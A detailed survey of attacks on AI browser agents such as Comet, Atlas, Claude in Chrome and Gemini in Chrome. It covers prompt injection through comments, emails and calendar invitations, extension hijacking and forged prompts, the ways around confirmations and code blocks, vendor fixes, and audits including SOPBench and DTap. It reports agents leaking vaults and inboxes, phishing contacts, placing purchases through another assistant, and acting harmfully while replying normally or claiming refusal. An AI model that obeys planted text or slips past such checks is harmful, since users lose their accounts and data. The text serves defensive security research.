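In a longer version of the same attack, Comet also changed the 1Password account password to one the attacker had chosen. It then collected the account's email address and Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires when someone logs in on a new device. The attacker had everything needed to take over the vault, while Comet gave the user a normal reply about the meeting. Zenity Labs notes that a second login factor would have kept the attacker out of the account, and that company-managed login would have prevented the password change. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from reading passwords in the open vault.

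Zenity presented its attacks on OpenAI's Atlas at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers judged Atlas the best protected of the products they tested. That makes it useful for seeing which protections held.

The first attack began with a comment under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment led the agent to a site the researchers controlled. The agent then opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account. The message invited them to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could in principle have spread through other people's agents.

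Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes four protections that the attack had to pass. One model checked for malicious pages and another for injected instructions. The third protection stopped the agent at WhatsApp. The researchers first took it for a block on the address, but it was a model's judgement about whether the user wanted the visit. The fourth was a standing instruction telling the model to ask the user before sending a message. All four depended on a model's interpretation of what it read, and the researchers found wording that got past each one. Atlas had marked WhatsApp as sensitive, and its red warning ribbon stayed on screen while the agent sent the messages.

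OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, lists the WhatsApp messages as harm to users. It also describes the attack as a proof of concept, so the entry should not count as evidence that criminals have used the method.

The second attack began the same way but sent Atlas to Amazon. The agent put a tablet in the user's cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button because OpenAI had written a block into the browser's code. Zenity Labs tried to get the agent past the block for a couple of days, then gave up.

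The researchers instead had Atlas open a conversation with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and ask it to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order and replied that an Xbox was on the way. It needed no injected instructions, because the request appeared to come from the logged-in customer.

OpenAI's block was a deterministic control, and it worked as specified, since Atlas never clicked the button. But the rule covered only one agent's use of one button, and the harm was the purchase. Atlas could still type a message into a chat box, which almost any policy would permit. Rufus had its own authority to place orders for the customer, so the message led to the purchase without the click. In terms of the confused deputy problem, Atlas was one deputy acting through a second, Rufus, which had the permission Atlas lacked.

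Checking web requests instead of clicks might not have helped. If Amazon's servers place the order after processing the conversation, the browser sends only a sentence. The harness would have to interpret that sentence to recognise a purchase, which is the kind of judgement that failed in the WhatsApp attack.

Other rules could have limited the harm without requiring any interpretation of the conversation. Amazon could require the customer to confirm every order that Rufus places, in a step that the agent cannot complete. The harness could block changes to the delivery address, in which case Rufus would have sent the tablet to the customer. The simplest rule would be a list of allowed sites fixed at the start of the task, which would have stopped both attacks because signing up for a newsletter requires neither Amazon nor WhatsApp.

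The most extensive account takeover involved Claude in Chrome. The user asked the extension to summarise recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the agent loaded the researchers' script, which copied the inbox to their server. The script could also share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. To take over Slack and X accounts, the attacker started a login or a password reset and had the agent pass on the verification codes that arrived in Gmail.

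Unlike most injected agents, this one ran the attacker's code, using the extension's tool for running JavaScript in the open page. Because the script ran in that page, the same-origin policy didn't separate it from the user's mail. Summarising an inbox doesn't require the tool, so a harness that withheld it for such tasks would have prevented this method of attack, although the agent could still have read verification codes on the screen.

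Zenity adds that the attack worked in the "Ask before acting" mode and used a second copy of Claude for the password resets. As with Rufus, limits on one agent are weak if it can hand the work to another agent with different limits or none.

Planted instructions can also take effect during a later task. Zenity used an old browser feature to add false entries to the user's browsing history, which agents then read as facts about the user. It reports that Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and that Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. Zenity's overview gives each result one sentence and omits the requests that led to it, so these results are harder to assess than the Atlas and Comet attacks. They still suggest that a harness should treat the browsing history as untrusted content, even though it is stored on the user's machine.

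### What the vendors changed

The responses ranged from new restrictions in code to no reply at all.

| Attack and product | Reported to the vendor | Response and last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, Comet (Brave) | July 2025 | Perplexity issued a first fix within two days. The attack appeared to fail by August 13, but later tests found the protection incomplete. |
| Puzzle page, six products (LayerX) | October 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI fixed it and Perplexity closed the report. Anthropic's patch failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. |
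| Calendar invitation to local files, Comet (Zenity Labs) | October 2025 | Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files in code. Zenity has bypassed the block twice. |
| Calendar invitation to password vault, Comet (Zenity Labs) | November 2025 | Perplexity tightened confirmations and let users block the agent on chosen sites. 1Password added optional settings. |
| Email to account takeover, Claude in Chrome (SecurityWeek) | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative". The attack had no patch as of August 2026. |
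| X comment to WhatsApp and Amazon, Atlas (Zenity Labs) | January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk and strengthened its protections. It has since retired Atlas. |

Most of the information about whether these attacks were fixed comes from the researchers who found them. LayerX, for instance, lists Atlas as fixed without explaining what OpenAI changed. Users often have even less information. When Brave disclosed two further bugs in October 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, could not tell from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed either one.

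Accounts of Atlas also differ. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the attacks remained unpatched, whereas OpenAI told reporters that it had deployed updates earlier in the year and extended them to the browsing features of the ChatGPT app. Both can be true, since better detection may make an attack fail more often without removing the vulnerability. In the statement reported by Gulf News, OpenAI did not claim that the updates stop these two attacks. The risk in the newer products therefore remains uncertain, even though Atlas has been retired.

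Perplexity's file block is the clearest example of a fix that doesn't depend on the model. The code blocks the agent from opening local files, but the user still can. Perplexity released the fix on January 23, 2026, and four days later Zenity Labs reached the same files by writing the address in a different form. A second patch blocked that method, and Zenity Labs confirmed on February 13 that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity later found another way to write the address that got past the filter.

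The two bypasses are better evidence of how Perplexity wrote its rule than of Zenity's conclusion that even hard boundaries are difficult to maintain. The rule apparently recognised certain spellings of an address, and a rule about what the browser finally opens would probably have blocked both bypasses. Engineers can reproduce each error of this kind and confirm that a patch removes it. They can't be as sure that a detector that blocks Brave's comment will block the next one, as Perplexity's repeated fixes in 2025 showed.

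1Password left the decision to its users by adding two optional settings. One turns off automatic login to the 1Password website, and the other asks the user before the extension fills in a password, using a pop-up the agent cannot see. Zenity Labs says the two together would have made the attack impossible. Both were off by default when Zenity published its findings, so anyone who connected Comet to 1Password without changing the settings remained exposed.

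## Attacks through browser extensions, and what closes them

The attacks on Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome described so far began with text that the planner read. Extension tampering, the fourth harm, doesn't need the planner to read anything hostile on a page. Researchers have used a browser extension, and in one case a website, to send an agent commands as if they came from the user or the vendor. A misled agent can also install a hostile extension or loosen the settings of the extension that guards it.

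### How a web page commands the agent

In many of these products, the planner runs on the vendor's servers, while the code that clicks and reads pages runs in the user's browser. Vendors often pass commands between the two through an ordinary web page on their own site. Comet's agent extension, for example, has an externally_connectable setting in its manifest that lists the sites that may send it messages, including perplexity.ai. When a page sends a command, the browser's main process looks up the page's origin in its own records and ignores any origin the page supplies. If the origin is on the list, the browser delivers the command to the extension.

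This check correctly identifies the page's origin, but not who wrote the script running in the page. Varonis points out that a cross-site scripting flaw on any listed site would let an attacker's script send commands that pass the check. Varonis assumed such a flaw rather than finding one, and showed that an attacker could then use GetContent, a Comet tool meant for reading web pages, to read a file on the user's disk.

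Varonis ran a similar simulation on Edge by impersonating Copilot's website on the network. It called a tool that returns the text of whatever page the user is viewing, and copied material from a private GitHub repository. A script could repeat the call every few milliseconds to track what the user was reading. When Varonis asked Copilot in the chat to open a website, Copilot replied that it could not navigate directly, but a script on Copilot's page could still call the navigation tool.

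These commands bypass the planner, so training the model to resist injection has no effect on them. A check on the planner's proposals would also miss them, unless it sits where the tools run and covers every command the tools receive.

Comet's extension also has the "debugger" permission that Claude in Chrome requires. The permission gives an extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which developers were using to inspect and operate pages during testing before browser agents existed. Chrome normally warns the user before granting this permission, but Comet's extension is force-installed and gets it without a warning.

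### The flaw in Claude's extension

In April 2026, LayerX found that Claude in Chrome trusted its vendor's site in the same way, and that an attacker could exploit this without a flaw in the site. Chrome lets an extension run a script inside a web page as if the script were part of the page, and LayerX wrote an extension that did this on claude.ai. Claude's extension accepted messages from that origin. When it received a type of message meant for introducing new users to the product, it passed any text in the message to the planner as a prompt.

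LayerX used this channel to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email, and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

LayerX says the attack works from an extension with no declared permissions. This is slightly overstated, since the extension must still be able to run a script on claude.ai. But users have little reason to suspect that an extension that works on one AI company's website can reach their email.

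Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX eventually got past this with a script that repeatedly sent a general "yes", even when Claude had asked for a specific reply. Claude also consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company-owned file with outsiders, so LayerX changed the Share button's label to look like a request for feedback and told Claude to click it. The planner judged the button by its label, which the attacker had written. A check on the web request that followed the click would not have depended on the label.

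Anthropic told LayerX on April 28 that it already knew of the problem and would remove the message handler. Its May 6 update kept the handler and added an approval step in Claude's side panel, where scripts in the page cannot click. LayerX bypassed the approval step by opening a second panel in the mode where Claude acts without asking, regardless of the mode the user had chosen. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that the bypass took three hours to find. Anthropic did not comment for CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’*.

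Anthropic then replaced free text with nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Manifold found that another extension could still start those tasks by forging a click on a button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately.

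Starting the Gmail task does not by itself send the mail to the attacker, but the attacker could get the agent to do this by sending an email with planted instructions in advance.

Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's finding. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 in July and found the same code, and the flaw was still unpatched as of July 14. The forged click worked with all three Claude models the panel offered, as expected for an error in the harness.

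VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks against millions* reports that the security company Koi found a flaw in the same extension earlier in the year. It let a malicious website send prompts to Claude without any click by the user. Anthropic has patched the flaw, but it shows that removing suspicious extensions does not block every way an attacker can send commands to an agent.

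### CVE-2026-0628 and Chrome's Gemini panel

An agent built into the browser was also vulnerable to this kind of attack. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome through declarativeNetRequest, a browser function that lets extensions such as ad blockers intercept and change web requests and their responses.

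Chrome allows extensions to alter the Gemini website in a normal tab, where the site has no special powers. Chrome also loads the same web app in its Gemini side panel, where the app can access local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. The barrier that keeps extensions away from the browser's own components did not cover the panel's requests. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* explains that the attacking extension weakened the app's protections and diverted one of the app's scripts. The attacker's code then ran in the panel with the same access as the app.

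Unit 42 used this to turn on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, read files and folders, and take screenshots of any HTTPS site. It could also display a phishing page in the panel, which users have reason to trust as part of Chrome. The user only had to open Gemini. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it promotes as a defence against such attacks, but Google reproduced the flaw and fixed it in January 2026, just over two months after receiving the report.

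The web address was the same in the tab and the panel, so a rule based only on the address could not have told the harmless case from the dangerous one. Chrome had to check which part of the browser was loading the page.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who had publicly described the Chrome flaw in March, published similar attacks on four more products under the name BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the attacking extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and another, declarativeNetRequest, to change network traffic. These let it place its own code in a page that the agent trusted.

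Comet trusted several Perplexity web addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The test site normally redirected visitors to the main site. Weizman's extension stopped the redirect, inserted a script and sent instructions to the agent. In Weizman's test, Comet summarised the five latest emails in the account and sent the summary to another address.

Attacking Edge required an extra step because its agent has separate modes for thinking and acting. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two events. Weizman inserted a prompt just as the agent switched modes and then restored its ability to act. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that the attack went through a marketing page that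 Microsoft had left accessible. Ankura (2026) reports that the attack on Claude in Chrome also went through a trusted marketing page.

| Product | Way in | What the extension gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | The Gemini app in the side panel | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 |
| Comet | A Perplexity test site | Control of the agent, local files, browsing history, screenshots | Patched, according to Ankura |
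| Edge | A marketing page and a timing error | Control of the agent | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | A variant of the same technique | Control of the agent | Patched, according to Ankura |
| Claude in Chrome | A trusted marketing page | Control of the agent | Patched, according to Ankura |

The evidence is stronger for Chrome and Edge, which have public vulnerability records and numbered fixes. The other three results rest on Forever Security's own account, although all five vendors paid Weizman a bounty. Nobody has reported criminals using the technique.

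Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing". A prompt injection arrives as page content, which the harness can at least label as untrusted, but a forced prompt arrives through the same channel as the user's own requests. This undermines defences that assume the user's instruction is trustworthy. SPIDES, for example, restricts actions that untrusted content has influenced, but a harness that attributes the attacker's prompt to the user would label it as trusted. If the harness also chooses the policy to suit the request, the attacker can influence that choice too. A list of permitted sites that the user or an administrator fixed beforehand would still apply, provided the harness enforces it on every command.

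### Whether the user is already compromised

All the BragJack attacks require a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Such a user is arguably compromised already, because an extension with access to every site can read the user's mail and click buttons on the page without an agent. *ceLLMate* excludes hostile extensions from its threat model for similar reasons.

The objection is fairly strong when an extension already has broad access and gains only control of the agent. An ad blocker that works on all websites can already see most of what Edge's agent sees. Controlling the agent still saves the attacker from writing code for each site, and the theft may be harder to detect because a legitimate component carries it out, but these are improvements to an attack that was already possible.

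The Chrome flaw is different because it let an extension switch on the camera without the user's consent and browse the disk at will, which the browser deliberately prevents ordinary extensions from doing. LayerX's extension, similarly, needed to run only on claude.ai but ended up acting in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. An agent that accepts commands from any extension lets extensions exceed their permissions.

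The objection also overlooks that users can end up with a hostile extension without making a clear mistake. Unit 42 notes that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to their existing users. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 fake AI assistants with more than 260,000 users, several of which carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" label. A threat model can reasonably exclude an extension with unlimited access to the browser, but excluding every hostile extension leaves out cases where the agent makes the attack much worse.

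### When the agent weakens its own safeguards

The case for the second direction of tampering rests mainly on product design, because how easily a misled agent can weaken its safeguards depends on how it is built. Chrome keeps extensions from running scripts on its settings pages and in its Web Store, so an agent that is itself an extension has little opportunity to install anything on its own. A native agent has only the restrictions that the browser maker wrote for it. If it can open the browser's internal pages and click there as a person would, it can turn off safeguards. The harness should block those pages based on what the browser finally opens, because Zenity Labs twice got past Perplexity's block on local files by writing the address differently.

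The agent could also persuade the user to install a malicious extension. Varonis describes a "data void" attack, in which someone publishes the only website about an invented product, so the agent finds and summarises that site when the user asks about the product. The site can start a download as the agent loads it, and the summary can include the attacker's instructions to open the file. An attacker could promote an extension in the same way. Blocking the agent's own clicks would not help, because the user would approve the installation, but an administrator could help by limiting which extensions the browser accepts.

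Settings can also change without anyone opening a settings page. Manifold found that Claude's side panel read its permission mode from its web address. If the address contained a certain parameter, the panel started in the mode that skips permission checks, and a red warning appeared only after the session was running. Manifold did not claim a working remote attack, and Anthropic classed the report as informative because only the extension could construct that address. But if a later bug let a page or the planner influence the address, either could also switch off the approval step.

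### What each mitigation stops

LayerX recommends that Claude's extension authenticate whoever sends it a command. The extension could accept messages only from named extensions, so web pages could no longer send it any. LayerX also suggests signed requests from the page, but these help only if a hostile script cannot obtain a signature. A script that runs as part of claude.ai can use anything the page's own code can, including a signing key kept there and the user's logged-in session.

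Checking whether a click is genuine has a similar limit. The check would stop the forged click that Manifold demonstrated, and Manifold says it takes one line of code. But a hostile extension that can alter the page could instead place the real button under something the user intends to click, and the click would pass the check because a person made it.

An agent is safer when it takes commands from an interface that other extensions and web pages cannot alter. Brave loads the interface of its assistant, Leo, from files inside the browser, and Varonis concludes that this effectively removes the risk of a scripting flaw on a remote site. Leo could not operate pages when Varonis studied it, so it shows only that the design works for a chat assistant. Comet has partly moved away from taking commands through a web page. The command to start an agent task still comes through the page, but once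 the task starts, Comet's extension communicates directly with Perplexity's server.

If a vendor needs a web page in the channel, the browser can block extensions from that page. Google's fix for the Gemini panel protects a privileged page this way, and a similar block on every page that Comet or Claude trusts would have stopped the attacks by LayerX and Weizman. The block would not stop a cross-site scripting flaw in the page itself. Anthropic also cannot impose it from inside its own extension, since Chrome decides where other extensions may run. Vendors can at least shorten their lists of trusted addresses by removing test sites and marketing pages, which don't need to command a user's browser.

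Dropping the "debugger" permission would reduce what an attacker gains from a hijacked agent, because Varonis found that Comet's clicking and scrolling depend on it. But GetContent belongs to a simpler group of tools, so Comet could probably still read local files unless Perplexity blocked that separately. The permission would also be hard to give up, because Claude in Chrome uses it to operate pages. An extension can imitate clicks with a script instead, but the browser marks them as artificial and some sites ignore them. Vendors can more easily remove capabilities that hardly any task needs. AI Central reports that Perplexity disabled a local interface in Comet after researchers disclosed that it gave system-level access without the user's explicit permission.

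Administrators can restrict a company's browsers to an approved list of extensions. This blocks an unknown extension whether the employee or the agent tries to install it, and it addresses both directions of tampering without requiring changes from the agent's vendor. However, an extension can change after it is approved. The fake assistants in Zargarov's study loaded much of their behaviour from remote servers, so their operators could alter it after the store's review. Administrators should also limit which sites approved extensions can reach, starting with the pages that can send commands to the agent. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) also advises organisations to monitor the agent's behaviour, which may reveal attacks that prevention missed.

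Most home users have no administrator. The Hacker News advises them to turn off "Act without asking" and review every extension that can change data on claude.ai. Turning off that setting restores the approval step against Manifold's forged click, but LayerX's second panel had bypassed that step without the user's consent.

The harness needs to load the policy from storage that neither the planner nor a web page can write to. Manifold recommends that Claude's panel always start in the mode that asks for approval, regardless of its web address. Each approval should apply to one specific action and expire after use, as LayerX proposes, so that a script cannot get actions approved by repeatedly sending general consent. Protecting the policy doesn't stop forged commands, but it limits them to what the user had already allowed.

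### Safeguards built as extensions

Several proposed defences for browser agents are extensions, because researchers can build and distribute an extension without changing the browser. A defence built as an extension faces the same threats as an agent built as one. The user can remove the defence, perhaps on the agent's advice, and other extensions can interfere with its input.

Browsers isolate extensions from one another. LayerX attacked Claude's extension through a channel that Anthropic had opened to claude.ai, without breaking into the extension's memory. A safeguard that accepts no outside messages and keeps its policy in its own storage would avoid that attack. An administrator could also force-install it, as Perplexity does with Comet's extensions, so that neither the user nor a misled agent could switch it off through the normal settings.

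The safeguard would still get unreliable information about the web. If it decides what a button does by reading the label, another extension can change the label first, as LayerX did to Claude. If it inspects web requests, an extension with declarativeNetRequest may be able to change those requests too, so the safeguard could approve one request while the browser sends another.

A check in the browser's main process can examine the final request after all extensions have made their changes, whereas an extension cannot be sure that it sees the final version. The check must also take its rules from inside the browser. Chrome's Gemini panel was built into the browser, but it ran a web app that an extension could rewrite.

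## Systematic audits of shipped browsers

Audits run the same tests on several browsers to compare how well they protect users. An attack demonstrated on only one browser can't provide that comparison. Some audits examine what each browser's harness lets the agent reach, while others plant an attack and count how often the agent leaks data.

### What seven browsers let the agent reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, both computer scientists, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Atlas, Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI Mode. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate web pages. Firefox's AI Mode connects the browser to a chatbot account the user already has.

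Their test pages described the tastes of an invented person, Alice. A page might state that Alice likes cats, while a frame inside it, loaded from another origin, stated that she likes horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice likes, and an agent that mentioned horses had read the frame. Other pages put a fact in a hidden element, below the visible part of the page, or in text that appeared only with the right cookie. The researchers counted one success as showing that the agent could read the content, and after a failure they repeated the request at least three times in new chats.

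| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads a password shown as dots | Types text when the user asks | Follows typing instructions on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, through auto browse | No |
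| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

A frame's origin never affected whether an agent could read it. The agents that read no frames are stricter than the same-origin policy, which lets a page read frames from its own origin. Their summaries leave out embedded content even when it comes from the same origin as the page.

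Reading across origins leads to theft only if the agent can also send the data somewhere. Copilot was the only agent that read tabs from other origins without asking, but it could not type into a page, so a hostile page had no obvious way to collect what Copilot had read. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude, Gemini and Comet could both read frames and type. An injected instruction could make them do one after the other, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner count these four as offering a way around the same-origin policy.

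Claude in Chrome could do the most damage because it could run JavaScript inside pages and frames from any origin. In one demonstration, an instruction in an embedded frame led Claude to rewrite part of the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed. On a public advice page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users against Claude in particular.

Chat memory could also carry information from one site to another. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice likes, drawn from pages it had visited on different origins. A false statement on a malicious page could enter such a list without any injected instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page that lists a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent at the time and still repeat the number weeks later, when its memory no longer records where the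 number came from.

Leo, Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode came out as safer, and the evidence is strongest for Firefox. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt containing the outer page's text and nothing about its frames. The user can read this prompt in the chat, so anyone can confirm what the model receives.

The researchers based their assessment of Copilot partly on its own replies, such as a statement that it could not interact with elements on a site. Varonis's test of Copilot's navigation tool showed that such replies are weak evidence about the code.

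Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its browser is among those that did well. But the tests are simple enough for others to repeat, and the study also found that Copilot has free access to open tabs, which reflects poorly on Microsoft.

### The attack on Atlas and OpenAI's objection

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft on Atlas. They built a page with a frame from another origin, an instruction to the agent and a form that submitted itself. Atlas summarised the page, including the framed content, and typed the summary into the form, which sent it to the attacker's server.

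The attack also worked in reverse, so a hostile frame could take content from the page around it. This is the more realistic threat because many ordinary pages contain advertising frames, while sites with private data often refuse to load inside another site's page or load there without the user's cookies.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, says Perplexity declined it too. The advice page attributes OpenAI's reason to "OpenAI and Firefox" but also lists Firefox among the companies that never replied, so "Firefox" is probably a mistake for "Perplexity", which would mean both companies gave the same reason.

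The objection has some merit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a full proof of concept on Atlas, but they call its injection "simplified". In their separate test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user's prompt told the agent to do what the page specified. An attacker can't count on a user to write such a prompt, and Gemini, Claude and Comet refused even with it. The researchers found no working injection for those three and claim only that the other conditions for the attack exist.

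The study's main claim is that if an injection succeeds, the same-origin policy will not protect the data. A vendor could refute this by pointing to a control that stops the data transfer after the planner has followed the page's injected instructions. The lack of a polished injection doesn't refute the claim, and Zenity Labs' attacks on Atlas used working injections.

A company that receives many bug reports has good reason to ask for a working attack, since its engineers need something to reproduce. That requirement works less well for a design weakness. For example, OpenAI could have blocked the wording of one prompt injection without making Atlas any less able to copy a frame's contents into a form.

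### Reading the code of open-source agents

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested products from the outside, so they often couldn't tell whether an agent couldn't do something or was refusing to. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues analysed the internal design of two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions. They found most of the extensions by searching the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent" in October 2025. The sample ranges from Vibe, a little-known browser, to Sider, a summarising extension with six million users.

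Most of these products keep the user's prompts and the connection to the language model in a background process, separate from the processes that display web pages. The extensions' content scripts send page content to that background process through the browser's message channel.

Lee and colleagues assume that an attacker has exploited a memory bug and taken over the process that displays the attacker's own page. Site isolation is meant to contain such an attacker, but in all nine products the attacker could send the background process a forged message containing a prompt, and the agent would act on it as if the user had typed it. In one demonstration, the agent fetched the victim's unpublished paper from a conference-reviewing site and sent phishing emails in the victim's name. A second attack used the same channel to read the agent's stored data, including past conversations and the access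 keys for the user's AI service.

Taking over a page process is much harder than posting a comment, but it is plausible. Lee and colleagues count an average of at least one Chrome flaw every two months between 2023 and 2025 that allowed it. The danger is greater in agentic browsers that install Chromium's security fixes late, and Trail of Bits found that many do.

The forged prompts resemble those LayerX sent to Claude's extension, but this attack works even if the victim has no hostile extension installed. Lee and colleagues recommend that the background process check where each prompt came from and that the harness restrict which processes can read its stored data. They chose open-source browsers because closed ones are much harder to analyse, so their results do not cover Comet, Atlas or Gemini in Chrome.

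### How often planted text moves data between sites

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often an agent carries data from one origin to another. In each attack run, the user first asks the agent to complete a task on a page that contains private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy order. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a second site, such as replying to a comment on Reddit. The attacker uses that comment, which the agent has to read, to ask for the private details from the first page.

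The benchmark combines ten kinds of private site with five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages as imitations, so the tests expose no real person's data and post nothing to live services. The attacker may own the destination page, as with a Google Form, or only be able to post on it. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for, so partial leaks don't count.

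Wang and colleagues tested Comet, Atlas, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. They ran the open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 combinations of sites. Comet and Atlas had to be operated by hand, so they got only three runs per combination. Adding up those runs gives the following totals:

| Destination | Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
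|---|---|---|---|
| Google Forms | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reddit | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| X | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Discord | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| GitHub | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All | 99 of 150 (66%) | 92 of 150 (61%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |

There were too few runs to conclude from the totals that either product or model is safer. The high figures for Google Forms are easier to explain, because the attacker controls the whole page and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so a request for private details looks like part of the task.

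These runs also weaken OpenAI's objection to the Washington study, because Atlas leaked the data during ordinary requests, with no prompt telling it to obey the page. The data passed through the agent's history instead of a frame, but the outcome was the one Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned about.

The open-source agents can be compared on the same model. With GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct leaked in more than 80% of runs for 32 of the 50 combinations, and BrowserOS did so for 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have better safeguards, such as BrowserOS's standing warning to the model about prompt injection. The warning may well help, but BrowserOS still leaked often.

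Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, in case the generated imitations were easier to attack. Violation rates ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the model and sites, so the generated pages alone don't explain the problem.

### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested how private data can leak without an attacker, when the user asks the agent to summarise a whole page, including a private frame, and write the summary in one of the page's text boxes. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the outer page in 100% of runs, with all three models and every combination of sites in this test.

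A planner that resisted every injection would still cause this leak, because the leak comes from following the user's own request. A detector that searches pages for planted instructions would find none. The outer site receives data that its own scripts could never have read, and if the text box is for public comments, everyone else can read the data too. Catching the transfer requires checking where the data came from and where it is going.

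The 100% figure shows that BrowserOS had no control that intervened, but it doesn't estimate how often such leaks happen in everyday use. The request was close to an explicit instruction to copy the frame, and Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without planted text. Many private pages also can't be loaded in frames. Atlas, Claude, Gemini and Comet can also read frames and type, so they could plausibly fail in the same way, whereas Firefox's AI Mode never receives the frame's text.

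Researchers disagree about whether every such transfer is harmful. Zverev and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy is the wrong main test for agents, since users often want data moved between sites and a leak can also happen within one site, as with the recovery email copied into a public profile. SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues published with the benchmark, asks the user to approve transfers, so wanted ones can go ahead. The criticism matters most for the runs without an attacker, because in the attack runs the agent gave private details to someone who had planted a request for them, which is data exfiltration under either view.

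### Attacks across simulated services

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of harms than SOPBench, which covers one kind of leak. It spans 14 domains, including finance, customer service and coding, and includes working imitations of more than 50 services and programs, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker tries different wordings and hiding places for its instructions and learns from its failures. The resulting benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks whether the harm occurred, for example by looking for an unauthorised payment.

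The agents were OpenClaw, Claude Code, and others built with Google's and OpenAI's development kits. None of these is a browser product like those Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested. Attacks planted by an outsider succeeded most often against agents built with Google's kit, at 55.7%. Claude Code was the most resistant agent overall, but attacks on it still succeeded in just over a quarter of cases. These rates pool all 14 domains, so they are not rates for browsing alone.

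Agents were more vulnerable to data exfiltration and privilege escalation, which depend on context from several steps, than to requests for plainly harmful content. Attacks succeeded more often in email, messaging and calendar services than in payment and shopping services. The demonstrated attacks on browser agents also relied heavily on emails, direct messages and calendar invitations.

Instructions hidden in tools, or in the reusable "skills" that extend an agent, succeeded more often than instructions in the content the agent read. Browser agents mostly face instructions in content, so the pooled rates may overstate their risk from ordinary pages. That could change if websites start offering tools to agents through WebMCP and the agents trust those tools more than page text.

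Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with Google's and OpenAI's kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. The researchers think this happens because the agents issue several commands at once, before considering what each will do. An auditor who read only the final reply would record a successful defence, so a sound audit has to check what changed on the site.

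### How long an audit stays valid

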